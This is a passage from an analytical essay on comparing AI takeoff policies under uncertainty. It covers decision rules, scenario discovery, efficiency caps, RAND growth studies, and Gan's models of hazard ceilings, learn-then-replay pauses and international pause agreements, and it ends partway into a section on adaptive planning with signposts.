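Suppose policy A fails in 200 of 1,000 runs and policy B fails in 180. If the policies are run on separate draws, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 percentage points, nearly as large as the 2-point difference. If they are run on shared draws, the analyst might find that B prevents 25 of A's failures and causes 5 new ones. The standard error would then be about 0.5 points, and the analyst could examine the 5 new failures individually.

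The score should include a policy's downsides as well as the explosions it prevents. Otherwise the study assumes its conclusion, because no policy can score higher than the strictest one.

### Four ways to pick a winner

Analysts commonly use four rules to turn a set of scores into a choice:

- **Expected value.** Multiply each scenario's score by its probability, add the results and choose the highest total.
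- **Worst case.** Choose the policy whose lowest score is highest.
- **Regret.** In each scenario, subtract the policy's score from the best score that any policy gets there. Choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.
- **Share above an acceptable level.** Choose the policy that reaches a minimum score in the most scenarios.

The scores in the table are invented for illustration. They run from 0 to 100 and combine safety with the benefits of AI progress. The average treats the three takeoff speeds as equally likely, and the acceptable level is 50.

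| | Waiting | Mandatory reporting | Strict licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff (ten years) | 100 | 75 | 30 |
| Medium takeoff (two years) | 45 | 55 | 35 |
| Fast takeoff (three months) | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| **Average** | **48.3** | 46.7 | 35.0 |
| **Worst case** | 0 | 10 | **30** |
| **Largest regret** | 40 | **30** | 70 |
| **Scenarios at 50 or above** | 1 | **2** | 0 |

Waiting has the best average, licensing has the best worst case, and reporting ranks first under the other two rules. Licensing has a regret of 70 because it scores 30 in a slow takeoff, where waiting scores 100.

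Each rule also depends on something the analyst has to choose. Expected value depends on the probabilities assigned to each takeoff speed. If slow and medium takeoffs are equally likely, waiting has the highest expected value when the chance of a fast takeoff is below 43 percent, reporting does between 43 and 52 percent, and licensing does above 52 percent.

When policies are compared by their share of acceptable scenarios, the ranking depends on the score that counts as acceptable. If that score is 30, licensing ranks first because it is acceptable in all three scenarios. Raising it to 80 puts waiting first, with one acceptable scenario of the three.

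Regret depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose someone adds an emergency shutdown plan that scores 85 in a fast takeoff and 0 in the other scenarios. The largest regret rises to 85 for waiting and 75 for reporting but stays at 70 for licensing. Licensing now ranks first, even though none of the original scores has changed. An analyst should leave out policies that nobody could carry out, because they can change the ranking of the rest.

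The worst-case rule compares policies using only each policy's worst run. In a large study, some draws may be so extreme that every policy scores zero, and then the rule can't rank the policies. Comparing a low percentile, such as the fifth, avoids this, although the percentile depends on how the analyst sampled the ranges.

### Scenario discovery

Scenario discovery searches the runs for a simple description of the conditions in which a policy fails. This description can help analysts decide what to watch for and how to improve the policy, which a count of failures can't do. A common tool is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. It looks for a "box", a set of limits on a few parameters, that contains many failures and few successes.

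1. Start with a box that covers the full range of every parameter and so contains every run.
2. For each parameter, try removing the 5 percent of runs with the lowest values, then the 5 percent with the highest.
3. Carry out whichever removal leaves the largest share of failures in the box.
4. Repeat until the share stops rising or the box contains too few runs.
5. Choose one of the boxes produced along the way, and drop any limit that makes little difference.

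The method is called "patient" because each cut is small, so one bad cut does limited damage. Shrinking a box from 1,000 runs to about 200 takes 31 cuts.

Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside a box, and density is the share of runs inside the box that are failures. Suppose a policy fails in 200 of 1,000 runs, and a box of 200 runs contains 150 of those failures. Coverage is 150 out of 200 failures, or 75 percent. Density is 150 out of 200 runs, also 75 percent. The two match only because the total number of failures equals the number of runs in the box.

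Before any cuts, coverage was 100 percent and density 20 percent. Further cuts usually raise density and lower coverage. If a smaller box contained 80 runs, 76 of them failures, density would be 95 percent but coverage only 38 percent. A regulator who wants to miss few failures needs high coverage, but density matters more if acting on a false alarm would be expensive.

The 50 failures outside the box may have a different cause, so the analyst can remove the runs in the box and search again. The 50 successes inside the box are also useful, since something must have protected the policy in those runs.

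PRIM can find patterns that arise only by chance, especially with many parameters and few failures. Drawing new runs inside the box and seeing whether the density stays about the same is a simple check. The method also works poorly when failure depends on a ratio of two parameters, because separate limits on each parameter don't describe a ratio well. Adding the ratio as another column in the data solves this.

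### Testing a cap on efficiency progress

A cap on efficiency returns is simple enough to test this way in Tadepalli's model. The model produces an explosion only if efficiency returns and capability returns are both above 1, so a cap that holds efficiency returns at 1 or below prevents one, however fast capability improves.

At the central estimate of 1.07, the cap has to lower efficiency returns by about 6 percent. At 2.52, the top of the 95 percent interval, it has to lower them by 1 − 1/2.52, or about 60 percent. If research staff grows at the central rate, the cap would reduce yearly efficiency growth from 2.5-fold to 2.4-fold in the central case and from 8.7-fold to 2.4-fold in the extreme case. A company might hardly notice the cap in the central case, but it would lose most of its progress in the extreme case.

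Preventing an explosion by limiting capability returns instead would take a much larger cut, 71 percent from the central estimate of 3.45. Tadepalli adds that any cut to efficiency returns slows progress in the long run when they are lower than capability returns, but a cut to capability returns has no long-run effect until it brings them below efficiency returns.

A government that doesn't know the true returns might order the same percentage cut in every case. The table shows approximate shares for several such cuts, applied to Tadepalli's input distributions.

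| Cut in efficiency returns | Share of draws that still have an explosion |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| 6% | 44% |
| 20% | 32% |
| 40% | 14% |
| 60% | 2% |

The 6 percent cut is enough to prevent an explosion at the central estimate, but it prevents only about a tenth of the explosions overall. In the rest, efficiency returns are too far above 1 for the cut to work.

The 20 percent cut fails in 32 percent of draws. The next table compares three boxes for those failures, with growth rates in log points per year.

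| Box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth above 1.15 | 70% | 76% |
| Efficiency growth above 1.15 and growth of research effort below 0.92 | 50% | 89% |
| Efficiency returns above 1.25 | 100% | 87% |

The box based on returns is the best of the three because the explosion condition depends on the ratio of efficiency growth to research effort. A 20 percent cut lowers returns of 1.25 to 1, so every failure has returns above 1.25. The successes in this box are draws in which capability returns are too low for an explosion.

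Tadepalli's pooled estimate of efficiency growth, 0.92, is well below the box's boundary of 1.15. But the source given the most weight in that estimate, which is based on the cost of running AI, gives 1.17, just inside the box. Whether a 20 percent cut would probably be enough therefore depends on whether one trusts the average or the most relevant source. That is a much narrower question than whether an explosion will happen, and researchers could answer it with better data.

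With a cap that adjusts to measured returns, the regulator wouldn't have to choose a fixed cut. This cap succeeds in every draw, but only because the model assumes the regulator measures returns correctly. If the measurement is 20 percent too low, a cap at 1 allows true returns of 1.25. The regulator could compensate by setting the cap at 0.8, but that would restrict progress in about 75 percent of draws instead of 56 percent. Only 49 percent of draws would have had an explosion without a cap. Whether the extra margin is worthwhile depends on the value of the lost progress, which Tadepalli's model doesn't include.

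### RAND's studies of automation policy

Two RAND studies come closer to a full comparison of policies, though they are about the economy rather than takeoff. *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) examines how a government could maintain or speed up growth while limiting inequality. Its model separates horizontal automation, which moves tasks from people to machines, from vertical automation, which improves processes that machines already run.

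Sytsma tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation across thousands of scenarios. The uncertain inputs included the rate of automation, the productivity gains from it, and how strongly production tasks depend on each other. Sytsma scored each package on growth in income and inequality, regret, and robustness, meaning the share of scenarios in which the package reaches the desired outcome.

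Every top-performing policy package included strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the objective. The packages differed in their treatment of horizontal automation. Whether encouraging or restraining it worked better depended mainly on how difficult new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads without help. Many packages achieved moderate growth, but very high growth required specific policies and technological conditions.

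The result on vertical automation is useful because it holds under several objectives. However, it may partly follow from the model's definitions, since improving an automated process raises output without taking another task from a worker. Sytsma also calls for better ways to distinguish the two kinds of automation in firms and industries. Until those exist, a government would have trouble subsidising only one of them.

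The later study, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), compares two extremes. In Tool World, AI only helps people work and do research. In Agent World, AI agents can replace workers and researchers completely. Part of the economy's output pays for computing hardware to run more agents, which produce more goods and ideas. From a chosen "takeoff year", cheaper computing power can also make the number of agents grow faster than the hardware that runs them.

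Sytsma ran both worlds from 2025 to 2045 on 1,000 Latin hypercube draws. Sytsma also graded the evidence behind each input, a practice other modellers would do well to copy. The table lists the inputs with the weakest evidence.

| Input | Range | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP invested in computing hardware | 0.3–10% | Weak |
| Gain in a researcher's output from AI tools | 10–90% | Weak |
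| Human workers that one agent equals in production | 1–10 | Highly speculative |
| Human researchers that one agent equals | 1–20 | Highly speculative |
| Agents per unit of computing hardware | 0.00001–0.01 | Highly speculative |
| Earliest year in which agents can replicate themselves | 2026–2030 | Pure speculation |
| Response of agent numbers to cheaper computing power | 0.1–1.0 | Pure speculation |
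| Change in how fast ideas get harder to find as agents take over research | −0.03 to 0.03 | Pure speculation |

The economy grew by an average of 5.8 percent a year in Agent World and 2.0 percent in Tool World, compared with 1.8 percent without AI. Agent World did worse in about 2 percent of runs, where agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce. The number of agents per unit of hardware affected the difference in growth most, followed by investment in hardware and the research productivity of agents. The evidence for all three is weak at best. The upper bound on agents' research productivity is also 10 in the study's main text but 20 in its table of parameters.

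In the headline comparison, Agent World's average economy is about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's by 2045, but a few runs with enormous growth raise that figure a great deal. The median difference in growth is 2.6 percentage points a year, which compounds to an economy only about 1.65 times as large. The smaller figure is more useful to a planner who wants to know what a typical run looks like.

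Sytsma also found that Agent World grew at least 25 percentage points faster by 2045 in runs where agents made up 90 percent or more of the research workforce, while partial automation brought much smaller gains. But the model calculates that share rather than taking it as a policy setting. Agents take over research in runs where they are cheap and productive, and those conditions would raise growth anyway. The finding therefore doesn't show that a government could get the same growth by pushing automation past 90 percent.

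Agent World is modelled without accidents or loss of control. Sytsma's most useful calculation for policy therefore estimates how much Tool World's safety and other omitted benefits would have to be worth to make up for its slower growth through 2045. The estimates range from 1.2 times 2025 GDP for a very risk-averse planner to 2.8 times for one with little risk aversion. The figure is lower for the risk-averse planner because that planner gives less weight to the few runs with extreme growth.

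Including the risk of catastrophe changes the calculation considerably. With the lowest risk aversion in the study, about a 10 percent chance that Agent World loses all its output from the start would cancel its advantage. At most of the other levels tested, and in principle at all of them, the study's utility function assigns total loss a value of minus infinity, so any chance of it would outweigh any amount of growth. The range of 1.2 to 2.8 therefore measures only the value of the growth given up, and a planner still has to compare it with a separate estimate of the danger.

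### What growth models can add

Neither study can show how fast takeoff would be. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, the takeoff year is an input, and the price of computing power falls by a preset 15 percent a year until it reaches a floor. Research by agents makes the whole economy more productive but doesn't increase the number of agents that a given chip can run, so the model leaves out the software feedback loop. The model also advances one year at a time, so it would miss most of what happens in a three-month takeoff.

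Growth models are better suited to estimating the stakes and the strength of the pressure to move quickly. Sytsma estimates that, at a discount rate of 8 percent, a takeoff one year earlier is worth 60 percent of 2025 GDP in the median run. The 5th and 95th percentiles are 20 and 380 percent. A takeoff study could use such figures as the cost of delay when scoring a policy, as long as it doesn't count the same benefits again elsewhere.

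The two kinds of model can also be run in sequence. A takeoff model would supply the date of automation and the number of agents per chip, and a growth model would use these to calculate output and investment. The online version of *GATE* (2025) already lets users combine parameters with policy interventions. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) built a simpler framework with only a few parameters. One reason was that published estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by orders of magnitude and rest on frameworks that are hard to compare.

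### Caution and hidden probabilities

Robustness rules differ in how much they favour caution. The worst-case rule favours it strongly, ranking licensing first in the invented table however unlikely a fast takeoff is. Regret is less one-sided because it also counts the benefits that a strict policy gives up. Ranking policies by their share of acceptable scenarios can even be reckless, because it places a policy that ends in disaster in 5 percent of runs above one that narrowly misses its target in 10 percent.

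Which policy counts as cautious also depends on the score. If the score measures only harm from AI, tighter controls look safer. If it includes delayed medical advances or the risk of falling behind a hostile rival, the worst case for a strict policy may be a slow takeoff in which the controls were unnecessary.

A more serious objection is that these methods claim to avoid probabilities but reintroduce them through the choice of ranges. This is true of the share of acceptable scenarios, because any share of runs depends on the ranges. Sytsma measures robustness by such a share, so different ranges could change which package looks most robust.

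The average in the invented table has the same weakness. Suppose the analyst splits fast takeoff into two scenarios, lasting three months and one month, and each policy scores the same in both. The averages become 36.3 for waiting, 37.5 for reporting and 36.3 for licensing. Reporting now has the highest average, but only because fast takeoff is counted twice. The worst case and the largest regret don't change, since repeating a scenario doesn't affect them. But both still depend on which scenarios the analyst considers plausible enough to include.

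Defenders of robust methods can fairly reply that the conditions for failure don't depend on the weights. In Tadepalli's model, a 20 percent cut fails when efficiency returns are above 1.25 and capability returns are above 1, however likely anyone thinks that is. The ranges affect how often the policy fails in the study, but not where it fails. An analyst can also test each policy against several probability distributions and look for one that does reasonably well under most of them.

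Critics can rightly answer that the final choice still implies a probability. If slow and medium takeoffs are equally likely and the scores include everything that matters, someone who chooses licensing is acting as if the chance of a fast takeoff were above 52 percent. This is a reason to publish the threshold.

If people's estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, they have to decide for themselves how much average performance to give up for protection against a bad outcome. With the original three scenarios, compared with waiting, reporting lowers the average score by 1.7 points and raises the worst score from 0 to 10, while licensing lowers the average by 13.3 points and raises the worst score to 30.

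## Pauses, risk ceilings and agreements tested under uncertainty

Invented scores can show how decision rules differ, but comparing real policies requires a model that calculates each policy's effects. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built such a model for AI takeoff and used it in two studies published in November 2026. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tests rules that a government could impose on its own AI companies, and *Agreements Have a Clock* tests a pause agreed between two rival countries.

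### The pacing proposals behind both studies

Gan takes the policies and several key numbers from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. It proposes four ways for the US government to slow frontier development:

- **Pause.** Companies stop improving their best models, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers.
- **Minimum shares.** At least 70 percent of computing power serves customers and at least 25 percent goes to safety research. Companies publish that research, so they gain little by disguising capability work as safety work.
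- **Older models for research.** Companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **Risk threshold.** Independent assessors estimate the danger from each company, and the government caps it at, say, a 1 percent existential risk per month.

The AI Futures Project considers the risk threshold the best option if the government can carry it out well. Fixed shares add most of their extra time while AI is still fairly weak. The project would rather have that time late in takeoff, when mistakes are more dangerous and smarter AI can help with safety research. It concedes that companies would pressure the assessors and that a hostile government could abuse their judgements.

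The project supposes, "for the sake of example", that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months, from the Automated Coder to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It puts the risk of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent with the risk threshold. It also estimates that China, though only four to eight months behind, would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. That would let an American regulator delay development for about a year.

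Gan uses these figures as inputs and stresses that they are judgements. Other estimates of the danger are much lower, such as the 5 to 10 percent given by the median AI researcher in surveys Gan cites.

### Hazard, capability and safety knowledge

In Gan's model, a laboratory divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent, and total computing power doubles every six months. Capability F rises from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at the end of takeoff. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S. The hazard, or rate at which catastrophe strikes per month if it has not happened yet, is:

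hazard = [h(F) + k(F) · speed] · e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the danger of using a model of capability F, which continues even when progress stops. The second is the danger of moving to a stronger model, which depends on how much capability the laboratory gains. Each additional 0.69 of safety knowledge, S, halves both.

In a slower takeoff, the laboratory passes through the same capability levels but spends more months at each, so the first kind of danger accumulates for longer. Delay reduces total risk only if the extra months produce enough safety knowledge. If safety research achieves nothing, limiting capability research to a constant smaller share always increases risk in this model.

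Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard. To get a starting value, Gan assumes that the fall from 75 to 40 percent came from a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, with no growth in computing power. This implies that one month of safety research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Gan calls this the fitted productivity and expresses other values as fractions of it.

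The fit is questionable because the AI Futures Project gave the 40 percent figure for a risk threshold, not a pause. Gan simulates a limit on hazard that slows development only once hazard reaches the limit. When this policy uses the full year of delay, the risk falls only to 64.5 percent. The fitted productivity is best treated as a unit of measurement.

### When a regulator can keep both promises

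Suppose the regulator promises that the combined hazard from all companies will never exceed 0.0492 a month, which is about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, so that the rival cannot overtake.

The regulator has to commit to a rule before learning how productive safety research is. Gan therefore counts a promise as guaranteed only if it holds at every productivity the regulator cannot rule out. This takes no probabilities, only a defensible lower bound. The following sum shows how high the bound has to be:

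1. Without safety knowledge, the final model's hazard from use alone would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. (A rate can exceed 1. This one means that catastrophe would take about 11 days on average.)
2. Reducing the hazard 57-fold takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. Putting all computing power into safety research makes learning 2.74 times as fast as the usual 5 percent share does, because returns diminish. At the fitted productivity, one halving then takes 2.9 months, and 5.8 halvings take 17.2 months.
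4. The regulator has 30 months: 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay.
5. Safety research must therefore be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as the fitted value.

Below 0.57, no rule can meet both commitments on any schedule, because the laboratory cannot produce the knowledge in time. Even 0.57 is optimistic, since the calculation assumes that the laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety for 30 months, leaving none to develop the model due at the end.

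### Learning first, then replaying development

Gan's "learn-then-replay" policy comes close to this limit. For the first 12 months, the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research and holds capability at the Automated Coder level. It then follows the full-speed path one year late. Because computing power has quadrupled during the delay, repeating the original capability research takes 12.5 percent of it instead of 50 percent. The other 87.5 percent goes to safety research until takeoff ends in month 30.

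The policy satisfies both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. It is an open question whether any other policy works between 0.57 and 0.69.

If safety research has a productivity of 0.69, the learn-then-replay policy leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a 75 percent risk at full speed, but that figure applies to the fitted productivity. At the lower productivity of 0.69, with equally dangerous models, the risk at full speed would be about 88 percent, so the policy reduces risk by more than Gan's comparison suggests.

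Customers lose all of the value of AI services in the first two years, and 13 percent of the value over five years. The five-year loss is small because services grow so quickly that, at full speed, the first two years contribute only about 7 percent of the five-year total. A government would have trouble defending two years without commercial AI by citing the five-year figure.

Better evidence about safety research would greatly reduce the losses from the guarantee. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, 7.5 months of learning would be enough, and customers would keep 39 percent of computing power during the replay. The five-year loss would fall to 4.1 percent, although customers would still lose about half of the two-year value.

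The low risk comes from this particular policy, because the ceiling alone does little to limit the total risk. A hazard that stayed at 0.0492 for all 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe.

Learning first also works only if knowledge gained from early models still makes later ones safer. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as capability rises, learn-then-replay needs a productivity of 1.07 instead of 0.69. How much knowledge carries over could matter more than the exact productivity, and there is little evidence about either.

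### How the rules compare

Gan also ran six pacing rules under ten assumptions about safety research, adjusting each rule to use exactly one year of delay. The table shows four of the rules and six of the assumptions. Each entry shows how many percentage points a rule lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent, the risk at full speed. A minus sign means the risk rises.

| Safety research | Minimum shares | Pause with safety research | Hazard ceiling | Older models for research |
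|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 58.6 | 54.8 | 10.5 | 6.8 |
| A quarter as productive | 15.3 | 20.8 | −24.5 | −12.1 |
| Three times as productive by the end of takeoff | 63.2 | 55.3 | 65.0 | 18.9 |
| Half of knowledge lost as capability rises | 47.2 | 41.9 | −1.9 | −0.1 |
| More productive as computing power grows | 70.9 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 36.0 |
| A fifth of safety computing power also advances capability | 58.6 | 48.7 | −23.9 | 6.8 |

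The ceiling is the nearest equivalent to the AI Futures Project's preferred option. It beats the other rules when safety research improves during takeoff, and the project cites that improvement as its main argument for saving time until late. When safety research is weak, the ceiling raises the total risk because it holds the laboratory at a dangerous level of capability for many months while the laboratory learns little. Minimum shares are the robust choice because they are at most 5.5 points behind the best of the six rules across all ten assumptions, while the ceiling is up to 82.5 points behind.

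This is evidence against waiting until risk reaches the ceiling before slowing down. It is much weaker evidence against risk ceilings themselves, because learn-then-replay stays within the same ceiling and leaves a risk of only 2 percent at the fitted productivity.

The table also depends on what stays constant when productivity changes. Gan adjusts the danger of the models so that full speed always carries a 75 percent risk, so weaker safety research is paired with safer models. With this adjustment, if productivity is half the fitted value and the ceiling stays at 0.0492, the ceiling raises the risk by 6.6 points. Without the adjustment, at the same productivity and ceiling, full speed carries a 93.5 percent risk and the ceiling lowers it by 5.4 points. In both cases the ceiling delays development by more than two years, so the regulator breaks its promise about the deadline.

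### When a rival keeps racing

The domestic model represents the rival only as a 12-month deadline. In the work on agreements, Gan adds a second country that starts six months behind and progresses through its own research and by absorbing the leader's ideas. Absorbing ideas supplies 81 percent of its initial progress, but this contribution disappears as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops.

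If both countries race, the global risk, meaning the chance that either causes a catastrophe, is 80 percent. A hazard ceiling that binds only the leader lowers the risk from the leader's AI alone from 75 to 65 percent but raises the global risk to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader late in takeoff, so the follower, which does less effective safety research, catches up at high capability. If the leader instead pauses for 12 months and does safety research, the global risk falls to 29 percent.

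Those figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes takeoff, for example because it uses its AI to protect the world. If the follower's takeoff also runs to completion, the same pause leaves a 94 percent risk. Nothing in the model determines which assumption is right, and the choice between them changes the risk more than the choice between most of the policies.

### Why an agreement has a clock

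If the United States and China both pause frontier AI development, neither gains on the other. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* includes such a pause, from 2035 to 2040. Each country has to trust that it would discover secret development by the other in time to respond.

In Gan's example, the time to respond to cheating shrinks during the pause even though neither country's AI improves. Chips keep accumulating, so a country that cheats later has more computing power and closes the same gap faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated on the first day, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheated after two years.

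Whether the agreement holds depends on the payoffs. Gan gives each country 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats without a response, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A cheat that the other side discovers in time gets 1.0, because the race resumes. Let w be the time available to respond, in months, and m the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of discoveries per month if somebody cheats. Cheating doesn't pay if:

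m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383/w

Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 per unit of m. Since cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, neither will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056 discoveries per month. Monitoring can stay within that limit and still prevent cheating only if w is at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9, and from then on monitoring strong enough to prevent cheating reduces each country's payoff by more than cooperation adds.

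The agreement lasts longer, through month 25.5, if both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, which makes cooperation safer and more valuable. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement through month 31.8. By then, the 36-month pause would end before a country that cheated could catch up, so the game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement.

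These dates depend on a fixed 12-month window for the leader's own cheating, although the leader's chips accumulate too. Gan also tests a shrinking window, assuming that a leader's breakout becomes decisive after the equivalent of the first 12 months of full-speed progress. With that window, the agreement ends in month 12.4. Applying the same formula to the other two cases gives the last column of the table.

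| Terms of the agreement | Response time needed (months) | Last month, leader's window fixed | Last month, leader's window shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6.89 | 18.9 | 12.4 |
| Verified, matched safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 | about 17 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 3.45 | 31.8 | about 26 |

Both improvements still help, but the agreement ends five to nine months earlier in each row. No version lasts close to the five years in *Plan A*.

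The payoffs are the weakest part of the example. Gan chose them for illustration, using a 10 percent risk of catastrophe if both countries comply and 40 percent if they race. The takeoff simulations put the risk at 2.3 percent for a completed 36-month pause and 80 percent for a race. With the simulated risks, a leader that discovered cheating early would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to respond would not be credible. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement is stable from then until month 10.4.

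It is also unclear whether successful cheating would gain a country anything. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still completes takeoff first, in month 39.6. Cheating helps the follower only if it can use its temporary lead before either side completes takeoff.

The evidence that the window is shrinking is stronger than the evidence for when it will close. Growing computing power shrinks the window, so an agreement that also froze the stock of chips would remove that cause. The AI Futures Project warns that unused chips will fuel a very fast takeoff when an agreement collapses, and a freeze would reduce that danger too.

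### A takeoff of 36 months

Gan reran both studies with a full-speed takeoff twice as long. The longer takeoff makes the regulator's promises easier to keep but much more expensive for customers, and it makes mutual pauses less effective.

| Result | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest productivity at which any rule could keep both promises | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Lowest productivity at which learn-then-replay keeps them | 0.69 | 0.59 |
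| Five-year loss to customers from learn-then-replay | 13% | 43% |
| Last month of the agreement, original example | 18.9 | 19.1 |
| Last month with matched safety research | 25.5 | 31.7 |
| Risk after a 36-month mutual pause | 2.3% | 10.3% |

Customers lose more because learn-then-replay now leaves them without services for 48 of the 60 months. The agreement's original end date hardly moves, partly because Gan kept the follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time in both versions, and those two numbers largely determine the date.

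### How much of the uncertainty the studies cover

The work on ceilings is strongest as an exploratory study in its treatment of the productivity of safety research. Gan varies this productivity from a tenth to twice the fitted value and reports where the guarantee fails. Gan also reruns the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent. The required productivity stays at 0.57 and 0.69, but only because Gan tightens the ceiling in the same proportion as the risk. If a law fixed the ceiling, the required productivity would depend on the full-speed risk.

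The regulator in this model knows everything else, including how danger rises with capability, how fast AI would advance, and how the productivity of safety research changes over time. In every run, half of all safety learning requires no dedicated computing power, and the rest has square-root returns.

The work on agreements varies more kinds of input, including monitoring costs, response delays, the follower's dependence on the leader's ideas, and each country's stake in a race, but it mostly changes them one at a time. With a two-month delay in responding, the agreement ends at month 10.9 instead of 18.9. If the follower relies entirely on its own research, there is no agreement from the start. Varying all the inputs together would show which combinations of moderate changes are enough to shorten or prevent an agreement.

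Gan acknowledges several simplifying assumptions. In both studies, computing power grows at a set rate whatever the policy, although companies might invest more to get around a rule or less because of it. Both also treat enforcement as effective and the hazard as something assessors can measure. In the domestic study, the deadline stands in for a race that the model doesn't contain, early safety knowledge keeps its full value in the main results, and the danger of each step rises only in proportion to speed. In the international study, the follower's program runs along a preset path, detections of cheating are always correct and public, and the countries never renegotiate. Gan notes that repeated renewal could make cooperation easier, while false alarms could make it harder.

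The largest gap is in takeoff speed, for which both studies use only two values. Gan calls 36 months a slow case, but that is shorter than every 90th percentile in the published forecasts for this stretch from the AI Futures Model, which Gan cites. Those percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years, and the medians range from 9 to 18 months. Neither study runs a takeoff shorter than 18 months, so neither covers the faster half of the forecasts.

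Gan's formulas make it easy to add a nine-month case. The table keeps the ceiling at 0.0492 for that case, but Gan reset it to 0.0358 for the 36-month takeoff.

| Full-speed takeoff | Months available with a year of delay | Months of learning needed at the fitted productivity | Minimum productivity for any rule | Minimum for learn-then-replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 21 | 15.2 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
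| 18 months | 30 | 17.2 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 36 months | 48 | 24.1 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

With productivity of at least 0.75, learn-then-replay works for takeoffs of 18 and 36 months but fails at 9, so a regulator who can rule out lower productivity but doesn't know whether takeoff will last 9 months or 36 cannot rely on it. A guarantee that covers uncertain speed has to meet the requirement for the fastest takeoff in the range, so the lower bound on takeoff length matters as much as the lower bound on productivity.

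The deadline is also hard to apply when takeoff speed is unknown. It allows each capability level to arrive 12 months later than it would have at full speed, but once the policy starts, nobody can observe that full-speed date. A regulator who overestimates the length of a full-speed takeoff would permit too much delay without noticing.

A wider sample should also let risk vary with takeoff speed. Gan keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent for both takeoff lengths, while the AI Futures Project expects faster takeoffs to be riskier. If the project is right, holding the risk constant makes the policies look safer in fast takeoffs than they would be. Fixing the ceiling in advance and sampling takeoff length, full-speed risk, safety productivity and the loss of early knowledge together would show which combinations make each rule fail.

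## Watching for signs and revising the policy

Gan's regulator commits to a rule before takeoff begins and keeps to it. A government could instead start with a mild policy and tighten it if takeoff turns out to be fast. It would have to decide in advance what evidence justifies tightening, because a debate that starts once the evidence arrives could outlast the takeoff.

### Dynamic adaptive planning

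Dynamic adaptive planning is a method for building such decisions into a policy from the start. Planners have applied it to problems such as sea-level rise in the Netherlands. It has five steps:

1. Choose a first policy and define success.
2. Name the conditions under which the policy would fail, for example with scenario discovery.
3. Fix the weaknesses that are cheap to fix now, by making failure less likely or less harmful.
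4. Choose signposts, which are observable quantities that change as a failure condition approaches, and set a trigger level for each.
5. Prepare a response to each trigger, from a small correction to a complete rethink.

A signpost has to be measurable, reliable and early enough to be useful. The people who would act on it also have to find it convincing, and some institution must have a duty to act. Most AI indicators don't meet this last condition, since nobody has to do anything when a benchmark score rises.

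### An example for takeoff

Suppose a government requires companies to report on their automated research but doesn't limit it. The government plans to pause frontier development if necessary, but a pause would take six months to put into force. This plan fails in every model run where progress runs away less than six months after the government decides to act. In the one-equation model, software efficiency is already doubling quickly in those runs, so the doubling time can serve as the signpost.

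The random-arrival model by Li and colleagues, which starts when AI does all of the research, gives a trigger level. With ε at 0.39 and improvements that each double software efficiency, there is a 95 percent chance that the time left before the runaway is at least 2.15 times the current expected doubling time. At the starting doubling time of 4.5 months, that is 9.7 months. After one doubling, the expected doubling time is 3.4 months and the 95 percent lower bound on the time left is 7.4 months. After two, they are 2.6 and 5.6 months, which is too late to start a six-month response with the same confidence.

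| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| First policy | Mandatory reporting, no limits on development |
| Failure condition | Runaway less than six months after the decision to pause |
| Signpost | Expected doubling time of software efficiency at frontier companies |
| Trigger | A fall from 4.5 to 3.4 months |
| Response | A pause on improving the best models |
| Time the response needs | 6 months |
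| Time left at the trigger | At least 7.4 months, with 95 percent probability |
| Time left over for measuring and deciding | 1.4 months |

A twelve-month response would have to start while the doubling time was still at least 5.6 months. That is slower than the model's starting pace, so the government would have to begin before AI had taken over all the research.

The trigger also depends on the size of the improvements. If progress came in steps of 1 percent, the runaway date would be much more predictable, and a six-month response could wait until the doubling time fell to about 1.7 months. All of these figures measure the time until the model reaches infinity. Dangerous capabilities would arrive before then, so a real plan needs an earlier trigger.

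### How much data an alarm needs

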